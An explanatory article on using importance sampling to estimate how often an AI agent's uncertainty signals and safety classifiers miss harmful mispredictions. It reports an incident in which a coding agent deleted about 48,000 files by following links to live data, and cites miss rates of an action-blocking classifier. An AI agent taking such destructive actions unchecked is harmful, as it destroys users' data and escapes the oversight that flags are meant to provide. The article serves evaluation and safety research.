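# Rare-event simulation and importance sampling for measuring how often uncertainty signals miss harmful mispredictions

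## What a miss rate is and why random testing cannot measure it

Rare-event simulation methods estimate the probability of events that are too rare to count by ordinary random sampling. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the first of these methods in 1951, in a paper on the transmission of particles, and chemists, structural engineers and people who test aircraft and cars have since developed their own versions. In the best-known method, importance sampling, testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur in life and then correct the count for the oversampling. These methods could also help estimate how often an AI agent gives no sign of doubt when it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless.

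Some software agents predict what an action will do before they take it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) calls the component that makes the prediction a forward model. The model takes a candidate action and returns the state it would lead to, including indirect effects, so that the agent can reject the action or defer the decision. The system in *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) does this for Microsoft Office. It simulates the next screen for several candidate actions, and the agent then executes one of them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. An agent that searches for the best-looking action can also end up favouring actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically.

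Suppose an engineer asks a software agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a directory of old test files and predicts that deleting it is safe, with an uncertainty of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one folder in the directory is only a pointer to the team's live data, and the deletion will follow the pointer.

Something close to this has happened. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to the developer's account, relayed in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had finished ten repair tasks without trouble and was rebuilding a test environment for the eleventh. In that environment, 614 folders were actually pointers to working files. The agent deleted roughly 55,550 files, about 7,300 of which were due to be deleted anyway.

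### Misses and catches

The deletion in the running example is a *harmful misprediction* because the agent's prediction of the consequences is wrong and acting on it would do harm. The 0.04 attached to that prediction is an *uncertainty signal*, which should be high when the prediction may be wrong. When the signal passes a set threshold, say 0.5, the system raises a *flag*, and the agent stops, asks a person or looks for another way. A harmful misprediction is a *catch* if it raises a flag and a *miss* if it doesn't. With a signal of 0.04, the deletion is a miss, but the same wrong prediction with a signal of 0.7 would be a catch.

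The definition depends on what *would* happen if the agent acted, so when a flag stops the deletion, testers can't see the damage it would have caused. To count catches, they have to run the action anyway in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) or have an expert judge it. The count excludes harmless mispredictions, such as when an agent predicts the loss of 200 temporary files and 210 disappear. It also excludes cases where the agent correctly predicts the damage and goes ahead, because that is a different fault from misprediction.

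*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared three families of uncertainty signals: scores computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, scores that measure agreement across repeated runs of a task, and scores from asking the model to assess its own work. It tested how well each score ranked successful runs above failed ones, across five language models and four sets of tool-use tasks, and no family was reliable throughout. In experiments on real agent traces, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Stated confidence is least reliable on a model's confident errors, according to *Proxy Confidence* (2026), which matters here because every miss is a confident error.

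An uncertainty signal can rank runs well on average and still be low on the few wrong predictions that do damage. An average ranking score therefore doesn't show how many harmful mispredictions the signal misses at a given threshold, so that has to be measured as a separate rate.

### The miss rate and the amount of unflagged harm

Write "harm" for the event that a case is a harmful misprediction. The miss rate is the share of harmful mispredictions that raise no flag:

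r = P(harm and no flag) / P(harm)

The probabilities are taken over a *reference distribution*, the distribution of situations that represents real use. We write m for the numerator and e for the denominator, the frequency of harmful mispredictions. Then r = m/e, or m = r × e.

People easily confuse r with m, but one agent can have a higher r and a lower m than another. An agent with a harmful misprediction in one action out of 10,000 and a miss rate of 0.1 produces 100 harmful mispredictions and 10 misses in a million actions. A second agent mispredicts harmfully only once in 100,000 actions, but its signal misses half of those cases, which makes 5 misses in a million actions. Its signal is much worse, yet it does half the unflagged harm. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run at all needs m, while someone deciding whether people can stop reviewing the unflagged actions also needs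 r, because r measures how much protection the flag adds.

A miss rate means little without the threshold and false-alarm rate that go with it, because a system that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard in which a second model reads each risky action that the coding agent proposes and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. This safeguard is a classifier, not an uncertainty signal on the agent's own prediction, but the same tradeoff applies. A fast first filter let through 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

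### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to measure any of these quantities is *plain Monte Carlo*: draw N cases at random from the reference distribution, run them and count. For the joint probability m, the estimate is the number of misses divided by N. Its standard error is √(m(1−m)/N), which as a fraction of m itself comes to

√((1−m)/(Nm)) ≈ 1/√(Nm).

A tester can expect to see Nm misses in N runs, and the relative error of the estimated miss rate m depends only on that number. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 observed misses, which means 100 million runs if m is one in a million. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the sample size has to grow as one over the product of the probability and the square of the relative error.

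Smaller samples can make an estimate misleading as well as imprecise. If m is one in a million, a tester who runs a million cases has a 37% chance of seeing no misses. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where they tested an agent that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. Their median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training for under 300,000. Running another 300,000 episodes as random tests would still leave a more than 5% chance of never seeing it fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent, 36 never failed during random testing, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

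The miss rate needs a different formula because it is a ratio. Among N random cases, about Ne are harmful mispredictions, and only those carry information about r. Each of them is a miss with probability r, so the standard error of the estimated miss rate is √(r(1−r)/(Ne)). Setting this equal to the standard error wanted, w, and solving for N gives

N ≈ r(1−r) / (w²e).

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derived this requirement for recall, the share of true cases that a classifier detects. Recall is one minus the miss rate, and the formula is the same for both. They set it beside the requirement for plain accuracy, which has no e in it. The difference is enormous:

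| Quantity to estimate | Frequency of harmful mispredictions (e) | Standard error wanted | Random cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 95% | does not matter | 0.03 | about 53 |
| Miss rate of 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 1 million |
| Miss rate of 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 100 million |
| Miss rate of 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 11 million |

In the second row, the million cases contain about 100 harmful mispredictions and 10 misses. The other 999,900 cases add nothing to the estimate, but someone still has to label them because nobody knows in advance which ones are harmful. Labelling only the flagged cases would not find the misses, which are by definition unflagged. At a minute per case, labelling all million would take one person about eight working years. As the last row shows, a better signal requires even more labelling to measure its miss rate.

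The figure of one in 10,000 is illustrative and may be too high. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million randomly sampled agent actions and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If only irreversible actions caused harm, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean that one in eighty irreversible actions was a harmful misprediction. The true frequency may well be lower for a competent agent, in which case N would rise in proportion.

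The table also shows why a predictor can have high accuracy and still miss harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 does harm, a predictor that labels every action safe is 99.99% accurate but misses every harmful one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, where they tested seven prediction models on recorded agent runs. A model could have fairly strong overall accuracy but detect risky cases poorly. In one of their traces, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and executed the action without checking further.

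The 17% in Anthropic's report, for example, rests on only 52 dangerous actions. For a random sample of that size, the standard error would be about five percentage points, and getting it down to three would take roughly 157 actions. Anthropic says the number is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The 52 are also not a random sample. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

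Testers can get more cases by writing tasks that make harmful actions more likely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes an independent test of the same classifier on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, which yielded 253 state-changing actions and a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's test. The two results need not conflict, because they cover different mixtures of situations, neither of which represents ordinary use.

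### Why vehicle testing met the problem early

Engineers who validate aircraft systems and self-driving cars faced these sample sizes well before people testing software agents did. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that failures can be extremely rare by the time such systems are tested, late in development, but the remaining failures can still kill people. For cars, O'Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating safety convincingly would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions, which would also put the public at risk.

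Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system is safe under every disturbance, is hard to scale to large systems, and no driving policy can rule out a crash caused by another driver. Acceptance and certification also require the probability of failure. The remaining option was to test systems in simulation, with the tests skewed towards dangerous situations.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

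Skewed tests are used to find failures and to estimate the probability that the system fails in use. Corso and colleagues define the first task, *falsification*, as the search for a disturbance that makes the system violate its safety requirement. In a stricter version, the goal is to find the most likely such disturbance. Developers use the results to discover and repair faults.

Finding misses is not enough to estimate how often they happen in real use. Suppose a tester builds 1,000 directories full of pointers to live data, and the deleting agent produces 50 misses. The tester still doesn't know whether users have such a directory once in a hundred tasks or once in ten million.

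Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict which starting positions would make the humanoid fall, then used it to choose tests both for finding a fall and for estimating the probability of one. Finding one fall took a median of 33 episodes, against 110,000 for random testing. Estimating the probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes, against 510,000 for random testing. Even with the model, the estimate needed hundreds of times as many episodes as the search. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to account for every *failure mode*, meaning every separate region of situations in which the system fails for a distinct reason. It also needs an importance weight for each case to correct for the skewed choice of tests.

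To measure a miss rate r, the tests must also find the catches, which are the harmful mispredictions that the signal flagged. A search for misses alone supplies the numerator of r but tends to skip the catches, which the denominator also includes.

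## Reweighting a skewed test set to recover the miss rate

Simply counting misses in a skewed test set usually gives the wrong miss rate. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are routine, such as clearing caches and old logs. The agent makes a harmful misprediction in 0.1% of them, and its uncertainty signal misses half of those cases because they look like other routine work. The remaining 10% of tasks are unusual, such as cleaning up directories full of links to other locations. The agent makes a harmful misprediction in 5% of these, but unusual tasks tend to raise the signal, so it misses only a tenth of those cases.

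In real use, harmful mispredictions occur with frequency e = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, and misses occur with frequency m = 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00095. The true miss rate r is m / e, or 16.1%.

The tester doesn't know any of these rates and runs 10,000 tasks of each kind. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the counts come out exactly as expected. The routine tasks produce 10 harmful mispredictions, of which the signal misses 5, and the unusual tasks produce 500, of which it misses 50. The raw miss rate is 55/510, or 10.8%, which is a third below the true rate. The signal looks better than it is because the tester oversampled the tasks on which the signal works best. If the signal worked worst on unusual tasks, the raw rate would be too high instead.

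### The importance sampling identity

Importance sampling corrects the count by giving each case a weight. Let f(x) be 1 if case x is a miss and 0 otherwise, so that m is the average of f under the reference distribution p. The tester draws cases from a different distribution, the *proposal* q, and records f(x)p(x)/q(x) for each one. Writing E_q for an average over draws from q, and E_p for an average over draws from p,

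E_q[f(x)p(x)/q(x)] = Σ q(x) · f(x)p(x)/q(x) = Σ f(x)p(x) = E_p[f(x)] = m.

The sums run over all possible cases, and integrals replace them if the cases are continuous. In the proof, q(x) cancels. A case that comes up five times as often in the tests as in real use counts a fifth as much each time, so its expected contribution is the same as in real use. The average of f(x)p(x)/q(x) over N draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of m, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test would approach m.

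The factor w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*. In the example, routine tasks make up 90% of use and half of the test set, so each has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each unusual task has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These weights are right only if the tester picks tasks within each group at random from real use. If the tester invented the unusual tasks, some kinds would be more overrepresented than others, and a single weight of 0.2 would not correct for that.

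The gain can be very large for a single rare event. The lecture chapter *Importance sampling* estimates how often a random walk that drifts left by an average of one unit per step gets past 10 on the right before it gets past 5 on the left. A million ordinary simulations produced no such walk. A million walks simulated without the drift, each weighted by the product of p/q over its steps, gave a probability of 6.7 in ten billion, with a margin of error of about 5%. Tests of agents can use the same product when a case is a sequence of events, if the tester knows the probability of each event under both distributions.

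Those probabilities are often available for text from a language model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from a version of the model that fails more often than the target version, then weights each failure by the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions assign to it. One batch of 1,024 outputs contained 124 failures to reweight.

### Which cases the proposal must include

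The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero, because a case the tester can never draw drops out of the sum and cannot be recovered by weighting. The proposal must therefore satisfy the *support condition*, q(x) > 0 wherever f(x)p(x) > 0. To estimate m, a tester may leave out any case that cannot be a miss.

The proposal distribution used to estimate the miss rate also has to cover harmful mispredictions that the uncertainty signal flagged, because a test set of only unflagged cases would give a miss rate of 100%.

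Leaving out routine tasks causes an error that is harder to notice. In the example, a test set containing only unusual tasks would give a miss rate of 10%, which is the true rate for those tasks. Running a million more of them would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the miss rate across all tasks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *TriDrive*, when they tested systems that warn inattentive drivers. They sampled clips from recorded drives for people to label, but their sampling scheme gave some drivers no chance of selection. In one group of alerts, only 58% came from drivers who could be selected. They used these drivers to represent the rest, and they acknowledge that this requires assuming the two sets of drivers are alike, an assumption that ordinary weighting does not need.

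### The variance of a weighted average

The estimate of m from N draws has variance

(1/N) × (Σ f(x)²p(x)²/q(x) − m²).

If q were proportional to f(x)p(x), the variance would be zero, but constructing that q requires already knowing m. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, rewrites the sum as the average of w(x)f(x)² under the reference distribution, so each miss contributes its real-world probability times its weight. Skewing therefore reduces the variance from misses with weights below 1 and increases it from misses with weights above 1.

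In the example, routine misses have a real-world frequency of 0.00045 and a weight of 1.8, and unusual misses have a frequency of 0.0005 and a weight of 0.2. Multiplying each frequency by its weight and adding the results gives 0.00081 + 0.0001 = 0.00091. With plain Monte Carlo, every weight is 1, so the sum is m, or 0.00095. Although half of the test set went to unusual tasks, the estimate of m is hardly more precise than it would be with random testing.

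The same calculation for all harmful mispredictions gives 0.00262, compared with 0.0059 for plain Monte Carlo. The skewed test set measures e much better because most harmful mispredictions come from unusual tasks. Misses are split almost evenly between the two groups, so the tester's loss on one group mostly cancels the gain on the other.

A poor proposal can also be far worse than random testing. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) discusses a normal (bell-shaped) reference distribution with a narrower normal proposal. If the proposal has at most half the variance of the reference distribution, the weights grow so quickly in the tails that their variance is infinite. This can't happen in the two-group example because no weight exceeds 1.8.

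### Dividing misses by harmful mispredictions

The tester now applies the identity twice to the same test set, once to the misses and once to all harmful mispredictions. Let a be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 for any harmful misprediction and 0 otherwise. The estimated miss rate is the ratio of the two weighted totals:

r̂ = Σ w·a / Σ w·h.

The division by N cancels. The full calculation is:

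| | Routine tasks | Unusual tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Weight per case | 1.8 | 0.2 | |
| Harmful mispredictions | 10 | 500 | 510 |
| Misses | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Weighted harmful mispredictions | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Weighted misses | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The weighted miss rate is 19/118, or 16.1%, which is the true value. It matches exactly only because the counts in the example match their expected values. In a real test, the counts would vary.

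Dividing the totals by 20,000 also gives the separate frequencies, with m = 19/20,000 = 0.00095 and e = 118/20,000 = 0.0059. Both estimates are unbiased, but their ratio isn't, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose one test set contains 12 routine harmful mispredictions and another contains 8, with half missed in each. The estimated miss rates are 17.1% and 15.0%. The larger count raises the estimate by 1.00 percentage point and the smaller count lowers it by 1.07, so chance variation makes the average estimate slightly lower than the true rate.

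The ratio is still *consistent*, meaning it converges to the true miss rate as the test set grows. Marchant and Rubinstein proved this for weighted recall, which is one minus the miss rate, even when the tester changes the proposal as labels come in. Every proposal has to meet the support condition, and the average squared weight has to stay bounded.

The bias shrinks as 1/N, faster than the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√N. Deligiannidis and colleagues proved that for weighted ratios of this kind, under mild conditions on the weights, the bias multiplied by the number of draws converges to a constant, and they give a formula for that constant. For the 510 harmful mispredictions here, the formula gives a bias of about −0.07 percentage points, which is negligible next to the standard error of about 3 points.

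General guarantees are much looser. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) cites an upper limit on the bias that works out to about 4.5 points for these weights. The limit is so high because it must hold for any quantity between −1 and 1, however badly the weights suit it. The paper's own method reduces the bias by resampling repeatedly from the draws, but a tester with hundreds of harmful mispredictions would gain little from it.

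The bias can matter when a tester combines many small test sets. If the tester split the 20,000 cases into ten batches and averaged their miss rates, much of the random error would average out, but each batch's bias of well over half a point would remain. The bias stays at 0.07 points if the tester instead totals the weighted misses and the weighted harmful mispredictions across all batches, then divides the first total by the second.

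### The standard error of the miss rate

The usual way to get a standard error for a ratio is the *delta method*, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the true value. Writing m̂ and ê for the two estimated frequencies, the error in the miss rate is exactly

r̂ − r = (m̂ − r·ê)/ê.

When the test set is large, ê is close to e, so the tester can treat the denominator as fixed. The numerator is then an ordinary weighted average of a − r·h, and the variance formula for averages applies. With the estimated miss rate in place of the true one, this gives

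SE(r̂)² ≈ Σ w²(a − r̂·h)² / (Σ w·h)².

Harmless cases contribute nothing to either sum. Each miss adds w²(1 − r̂)² to the numerator and each catch adds w²r̂². If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to r(1 − r)/(Ne), the plain Monte Carlo variance from the previous section.

In the example, (1 − r̂)² is 0.704 and r̂² is 0.026. The two groups contribute:

- **Routine tasks:** 1.8² × (5 × 0.704 + 5 × 0.026) = 11.8
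- **Unusual tasks:** 0.2² × (50 × 0.704 + 450 × 0.026) = 1.9

The total is 13.7. Dividing its square root, 3.70, by 118 gives a standard error of 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 10% to 22%. The formula assumes that the number of tasks drawn of each kind is random. Fixing the numbers at 10,000 each reduces the standard error by less than 0.1%.

The test set contains 510 harmful mispredictions, but about 86% of the variance in the estimated miss rate comes from the ten routine ones. If the signal missed one more of those ten, the estimate would rise by 1.5 points. One more miss among the 500 unusual ones would raise it by less than 0.2 points.

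Plain Monte Carlo with 20,000 cases would have produced only about 118 harmful mispredictions, but its standard error would have been 3.4 points, barely worse than the skewed estimate's 3.1. Adding 10,000 unusual tasks would reduce the skewed estimate's standard error only to 3.0 points, while adding 10,000 routine tasks would reduce it to 2.4. Including more failures in the test set isn't enough to measure the miss rate well, because precision also depends on which tasks the failures come from.

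The tester computes m̂ and ê from the same cases, and every miss raises both, so their errors partly cancel in the ratio. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 3.7 points, about a fifth too large.

The driver-warning test had a more extreme version of the same imbalance. Wang and colleagues measured the share of driving events for which each system gave a timely alert, using the same ratio of weighted totals. They oversampled moments when the systems disagreed and took only 40 clips from the long stretches when no system gave an alert, so each of those clips represented a lot of driving. For driving with the car's assistance switched on, five of the 33 sampled events, all from the stretches without alerts, carried 99.7% of the weight, and one of them carried 42.5%. One system's estimated recall was 41%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 93%, which is too wide to show whether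 the system is any good. Because a miss rate must include events with no alert nearby, a sampling plan that concentrates on alerts will tend to give the misses the largest weights.

A tester who only needs to know whether the miss rate is below some limit doesn't have to divide m by e. The miss rate is below 25% when m − 0.25e is below zero, and that difference is a single weighted average with no ratio bias. In the example, the weighted total is 19 − 0.25 × 118 = −10.5, with a standard error of 3.5. This is three standard errors below zero, which is good evidence that the miss rate is under 25%. *ACTIS* (2026), a method for tuning filters that search records by meaning, similarly expresses each precision or recall target as a margin between simpler rates, which it estimates with importance weights.

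### When the reference distribution is known only up to a constant

Testers often know how likely one case is relative to another without knowing either probability exactly. Suppose a program generates realistic requests and a filter then discards the invalid ones. The tester can calculate the probability that the program generates a given request. But the reference distribution covers only requests that pass the filter, so the tester has to divide each probability by the share of generated requests that pass, which may be unknown.

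Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the miss rate, because the constant multiplies both the weighted misses and the weighted harmful mispredictions and cancels in their ratio. The standard error doesn't change either. In the running example, it is therefore enough to know that routine tasks are nine times as common as unusual ones. With weights of 9 for routine tasks and 1 for unusual ones, the miss rate is (5 × 9 + 50)/(10 × 9 + 500) = 95/590, or 16.1%, as before.

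The separate frequencies m and e do depend on the constant, so the tester estimates them by dividing by the total weight of all the cases, including the harmless ones, instead of by N. This is called *self-normalised importance sampling*. The 20,000 cases have a total weight of 10,000 × 9 + 10,000 × 1 = 100,000, so m is 95/100,000 = 0.00095 and e is 590/100,000 = 0.0059, as before.

Each of these estimates is now itself a ratio, with a small bias of order 1/N. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) describes the self-normalised estimator as a ratio of two correlated estimates from the same draws. It is often more precise than the ordinary estimator, and it may be the only one available when the normalising constant is unknown.

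Self-normalisation also makes the support condition stricter. Owen points out that q must be positive wherever p is, even where the event cannot happen. Suppose a tester leaves out all requests that only read files, reasoning that reading a file can't do harm. With exact weights, the estimates of m and e remain correct. With self-normalised weights, the total weight is too small, so both estimates are too high by the same factor, and the estimated miss rate is still right.

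## Choosing which cases to test when the target is a miss rate

The weights correct for any proposal that meets the support condition, but one proposal can need thousands of times as many labels as another. For m, the frequency of misses, the zero-variance proposal from the previous section draws only misses, each in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. Every draw then has a weight of exactly m, so a single test case gives the correct value.

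The tester can't build this proposal without already knowing m and which cases are misses, but can use it as a target. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failures of language models by moving its proposal towards this target in stages. The target is wrong for a miss rate because it never draws harmful mispredictions that the signal catches.

### The best proposal for a ratio

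Marchant and Rubinstein worked out which proposal gives the smallest variance in large samples for a whole family of performance measures, including ratios such as recall. For the miss rate, the result follows from the standard error in the previous section, where a miss contributes w²(1 − r)², a catch contributes w²r² and a harmless case contributes nothing. Write h(x) for the chance that case x turns out to be a harmful misprediction, judged from what the tester can see before running it. The best proposal is

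- q(x) ∝ p(x) · (1 − r) · √h(x) for unflagged cases,
- q(x) ∝ p(x) · r · √h(x) for flagged cases.

The tester can usually sort every case into flagged or unflagged with little effort, because the agent makes its prediction and reports its uncertainty without carrying out the action. Finding out whether the prediction was wrong and harmful takes more effort.

If the miss rate is 0.1, an unflagged case should be sampled with nine times the probability of a flagged case that is equally common and equally risky. Only a tenth of harmful mispredictions are then misses, so each miss moves the estimate nine times as far as a flagged harmful misprediction with the same weight. At a miss rate of 0.01, the factor is 99. Above 0.5, flagged cases should have the higher sampling probability.

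The square root keeps the tester from neglecting cases that look safe. A case with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is drawn a hundredth as often as a case that is certain to do harm. Under strict proportion, it would be drawn only a ten-thousandth as often. If it then did harm, it would carry 10,000 times the weight of the certain case, and one such case could dominate the estimate.

In the running example of routine and unusual tasks, the true miss rate is 16.1%. Suppose the signal flags 1% of the routine tasks and 20% of the unusual ones. If the tester knows nothing else about each task, the best proposal is:

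| Kind of task | Share of real use | Chance of harm | Share of test draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, unflagged | 89.1% | 0.05% | 70.1% |
| Routine, flagged | 0.9% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Unusual, unflagged | 8.0% | 0.6% | 22.1% |
| Unusual, flagged | 2.0% | 22.5% | 6.4% |

The best possible proposal assigns more than nine in ten draws to unflagged tasks, although flagged ones are far more likely to be harmful. With 20,000 cases, its standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for random testing and 3.1 for the even split between routine and unusual tasks. The gain is small because only one in 2,000 routine unflagged tasks is harmful, and the tester has no information that distinguishes it from the rest.

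Better information can greatly reduce the standard error. If a quick scan for links to other locations marks 1% of the unflagged tasks of each kind, and the marked tasks contain 90% of the misses, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Even then, about 64% of the draws should go to unflagged tasks that the scan did not mark. They contain only a tenth of the misses, but there are so many of them that a tester who drew too few would have to give each miss found there a very large weight.

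### The limit when the outcomes are known

The other extreme is a tester who knows every outcome in advance, so h(x) is always 0 or 1. Misses make up a share re of real use and catches a share (1 − r)e. Multiplying these shares by the factors in the proposal gives (1 − r) · re for misses and r · (1 − r)e for catches. These are equal, so the draws split evenly between misses and catches, whatever the miss rate.

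Each miss then has a weight of 2re and each catch a weight of 2(1 − r)e. Putting these into the variance formula gives

(1/N) × [½ · (2re)² · (1 − r)² + ½ · (2(1 − r)e)² · r²] / e² = 4r²(1 − r)²/N.

The standard error does not depend on the harm frequency e. At r = 0.1, a hundred such draws give a standard error of 0.018. If harmful mispredictions occur once in 10,000 cases, random testing needs about 2.8 million cases to reach the same standard error. Drawing only harmful cases reduces the number needed by a factor of 10,000, and balancing misses against catches reduces it by a further factor of 2.8.

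The rule also depends on r, the miss rate the tester is trying to find, but a rough guess is good enough. If the true rate is 10% and the tester has perfect knowledge of the outcomes, guessing 30% raises the standard error by about a quarter compared with using the true rate, and guessing 3% raises it by about a fifth.

Some error remains even with perfect knowledge because the number of misses among the draws is random. A test set with 55 misses and 45 catches would give an estimate of 12.0%, and one with 45 misses and 55 catches would give 8.3%. In *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020) derive a lower bound on the error of any estimate that uses one set of draws for both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio. For a miss rate, this bound is the same 4r²(1 − r)²/N.

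Rainforth and colleagues avoid the floor by using separate test sets. The tester draws one set from a proposal concentrated on misses to estimate m, draws another from a proposal concentrated on all harmful mispredictions to estimate e, and divides the first estimate by the second. Each estimate can in principle reach zero variance, so one draw from each of two perfect proposals would give the exact ratio. In a one-dimensional demonstration with proposals built by hand, the errors were about a hundred times smaller than those of the best possible estimate from a single test set.

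Separate sets can do worse when the proposals are imperfect. *Generalizing self-normalized importance sampling with couplings* (2024) points out that the two estimates become independent, so their errors no longer cancel. In the running example, running the even split twice, once for each estimate, would double the number of draws and still raise the standard error from 3.1 points to 3.7. Separate sets help when misses look quite different from harmful mispredictions in general and the tester can target each. The tester must also know the exact probability of every draw under both proposals, because an unknown constant in either one does not cancel.

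### Updating the proposal as labels arrive

In practice, the tester starts with a poor idea of h(x) and improves it by labelling. The algorithm of Marchant and Rubinstein, applied to an agent, goes as follows:

1. Draw a large pool of tasks from the reference distribution. Run the agent on each up to the point of acting, and record its prediction and whether it raised a flag.
2. Build a provisional model of harm from whatever scores are available. Marchant and Rubinstein sort their pool into 256 bins by score and link the bins in a tree, so that a label in one bin also shifts the estimates for its neighbours.
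3. Compute the proposal from this model and the current estimate of r, with a small minimum so that no case that might be harmful has a zero chance of selection.
4. Draw a batch of cases and record each one's weight, using the proposal in force at that moment.
5. Label the batch by running the actions in a sandbox or asking an expert.
6. Update the model of harm and the estimate of r, then return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

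The final estimate is the usual ratio of weighted totals. Small batches work better because the proposal improves sooner, but people can label fewer cases in parallel. When a case always has the same label, the algorithm uses the estimated chance of harm in step 3 without the square root. The two versions give the same result once the model is certain, since 0 and 1 are their own square roots.

Marchant and Rubinstein tried this on seven datasets whose labels they already had, repeating each evaluation 1,000 times. The tasks included matching records from two databases, detecting credit card fraud and predicting which drivers would make an insurance claim. The most imbalanced pool had 676,267 pairs of records, with about 3,400 non-matches for every match. They mainly estimated the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the classifier's positive calls that are correct).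 After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on six of the seven datasets.

On one record-matching pool with about 1,075 non-matches per match, random sampling and stratified sampling each had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the skewed methods. The stratified method divided the pool by score and sampled each part in proportion to its size. Random and stratified sampling were both competitive where the rare class was less rare. Adapting the proposal added little when the classifier's initial scores were accurate.

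The test closest to measuring a miss rate used the same pool to estimate recall and precision at every threshold. A random sample of 5,000 labeled pairs would contain only about five matches, and the resulting curves were so erratic that Marchant and Rubinstein call them essentially useless. The curves from skewed sampling stayed close to the true one.

### When the tester's guess about risk is poor

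Later work, called *active testing* after *Active Testing* (2021), applies the same idea to the average error of large models. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the model under test is likely to be wrong, and the tester labels those cases more often. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as the surrogate. On text-classification tasks, this typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random labelling, and a surrogate a tenth the size of the model under test still worked. One of the failures came from a dataset with many wrong labels.

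Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried weighted sampling on models that write free-form answers, and it did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to surrogates that are overconfident on cases that are hard for the target. Such a case gets a low sampling probability and therefore a huge weight if it is drawn. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that random labelling beat standard active testing on two image-classification datasets, probably because their surrogate predicted the losses badly.

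The agent's own uncertainty signal is the obvious starting score for h(x), but a poor one for measuring miss rates. Every miss has a low value of that signal by definition, so a proposal built on it would oversample the catches and neglect the misses. The tester needs a different guide to risk, such as whether an action can be undone, what it affects, or a risk estimate from a model that does not share the agent's blind spots.

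Liu and colleagues got better results by using the surrogate to sort the questions into five groups, according to how much its repeated answers differed in meaning. They then sampled at random within each group, so every case in a group had the same weight and one bad guess by the surrogate could not give a case an enormous weight. They assigned more labels to groups where the surrogate's answers suggested more variable results. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

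The best way to divide labels among such groups when estimating an average, published by Jerzy Neyman in 1934, is in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. Testers have to estimate that standard deviation from a few early labels. If those labels show no errors in a group, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and a tester who relies on that estimate stops sampling the group. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated a pool of five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. Using the early estimates without adjustment led to mean squared errors up to 79 times those of the ideal division, compared with at most 1.5 times when every group got the same number of labels.

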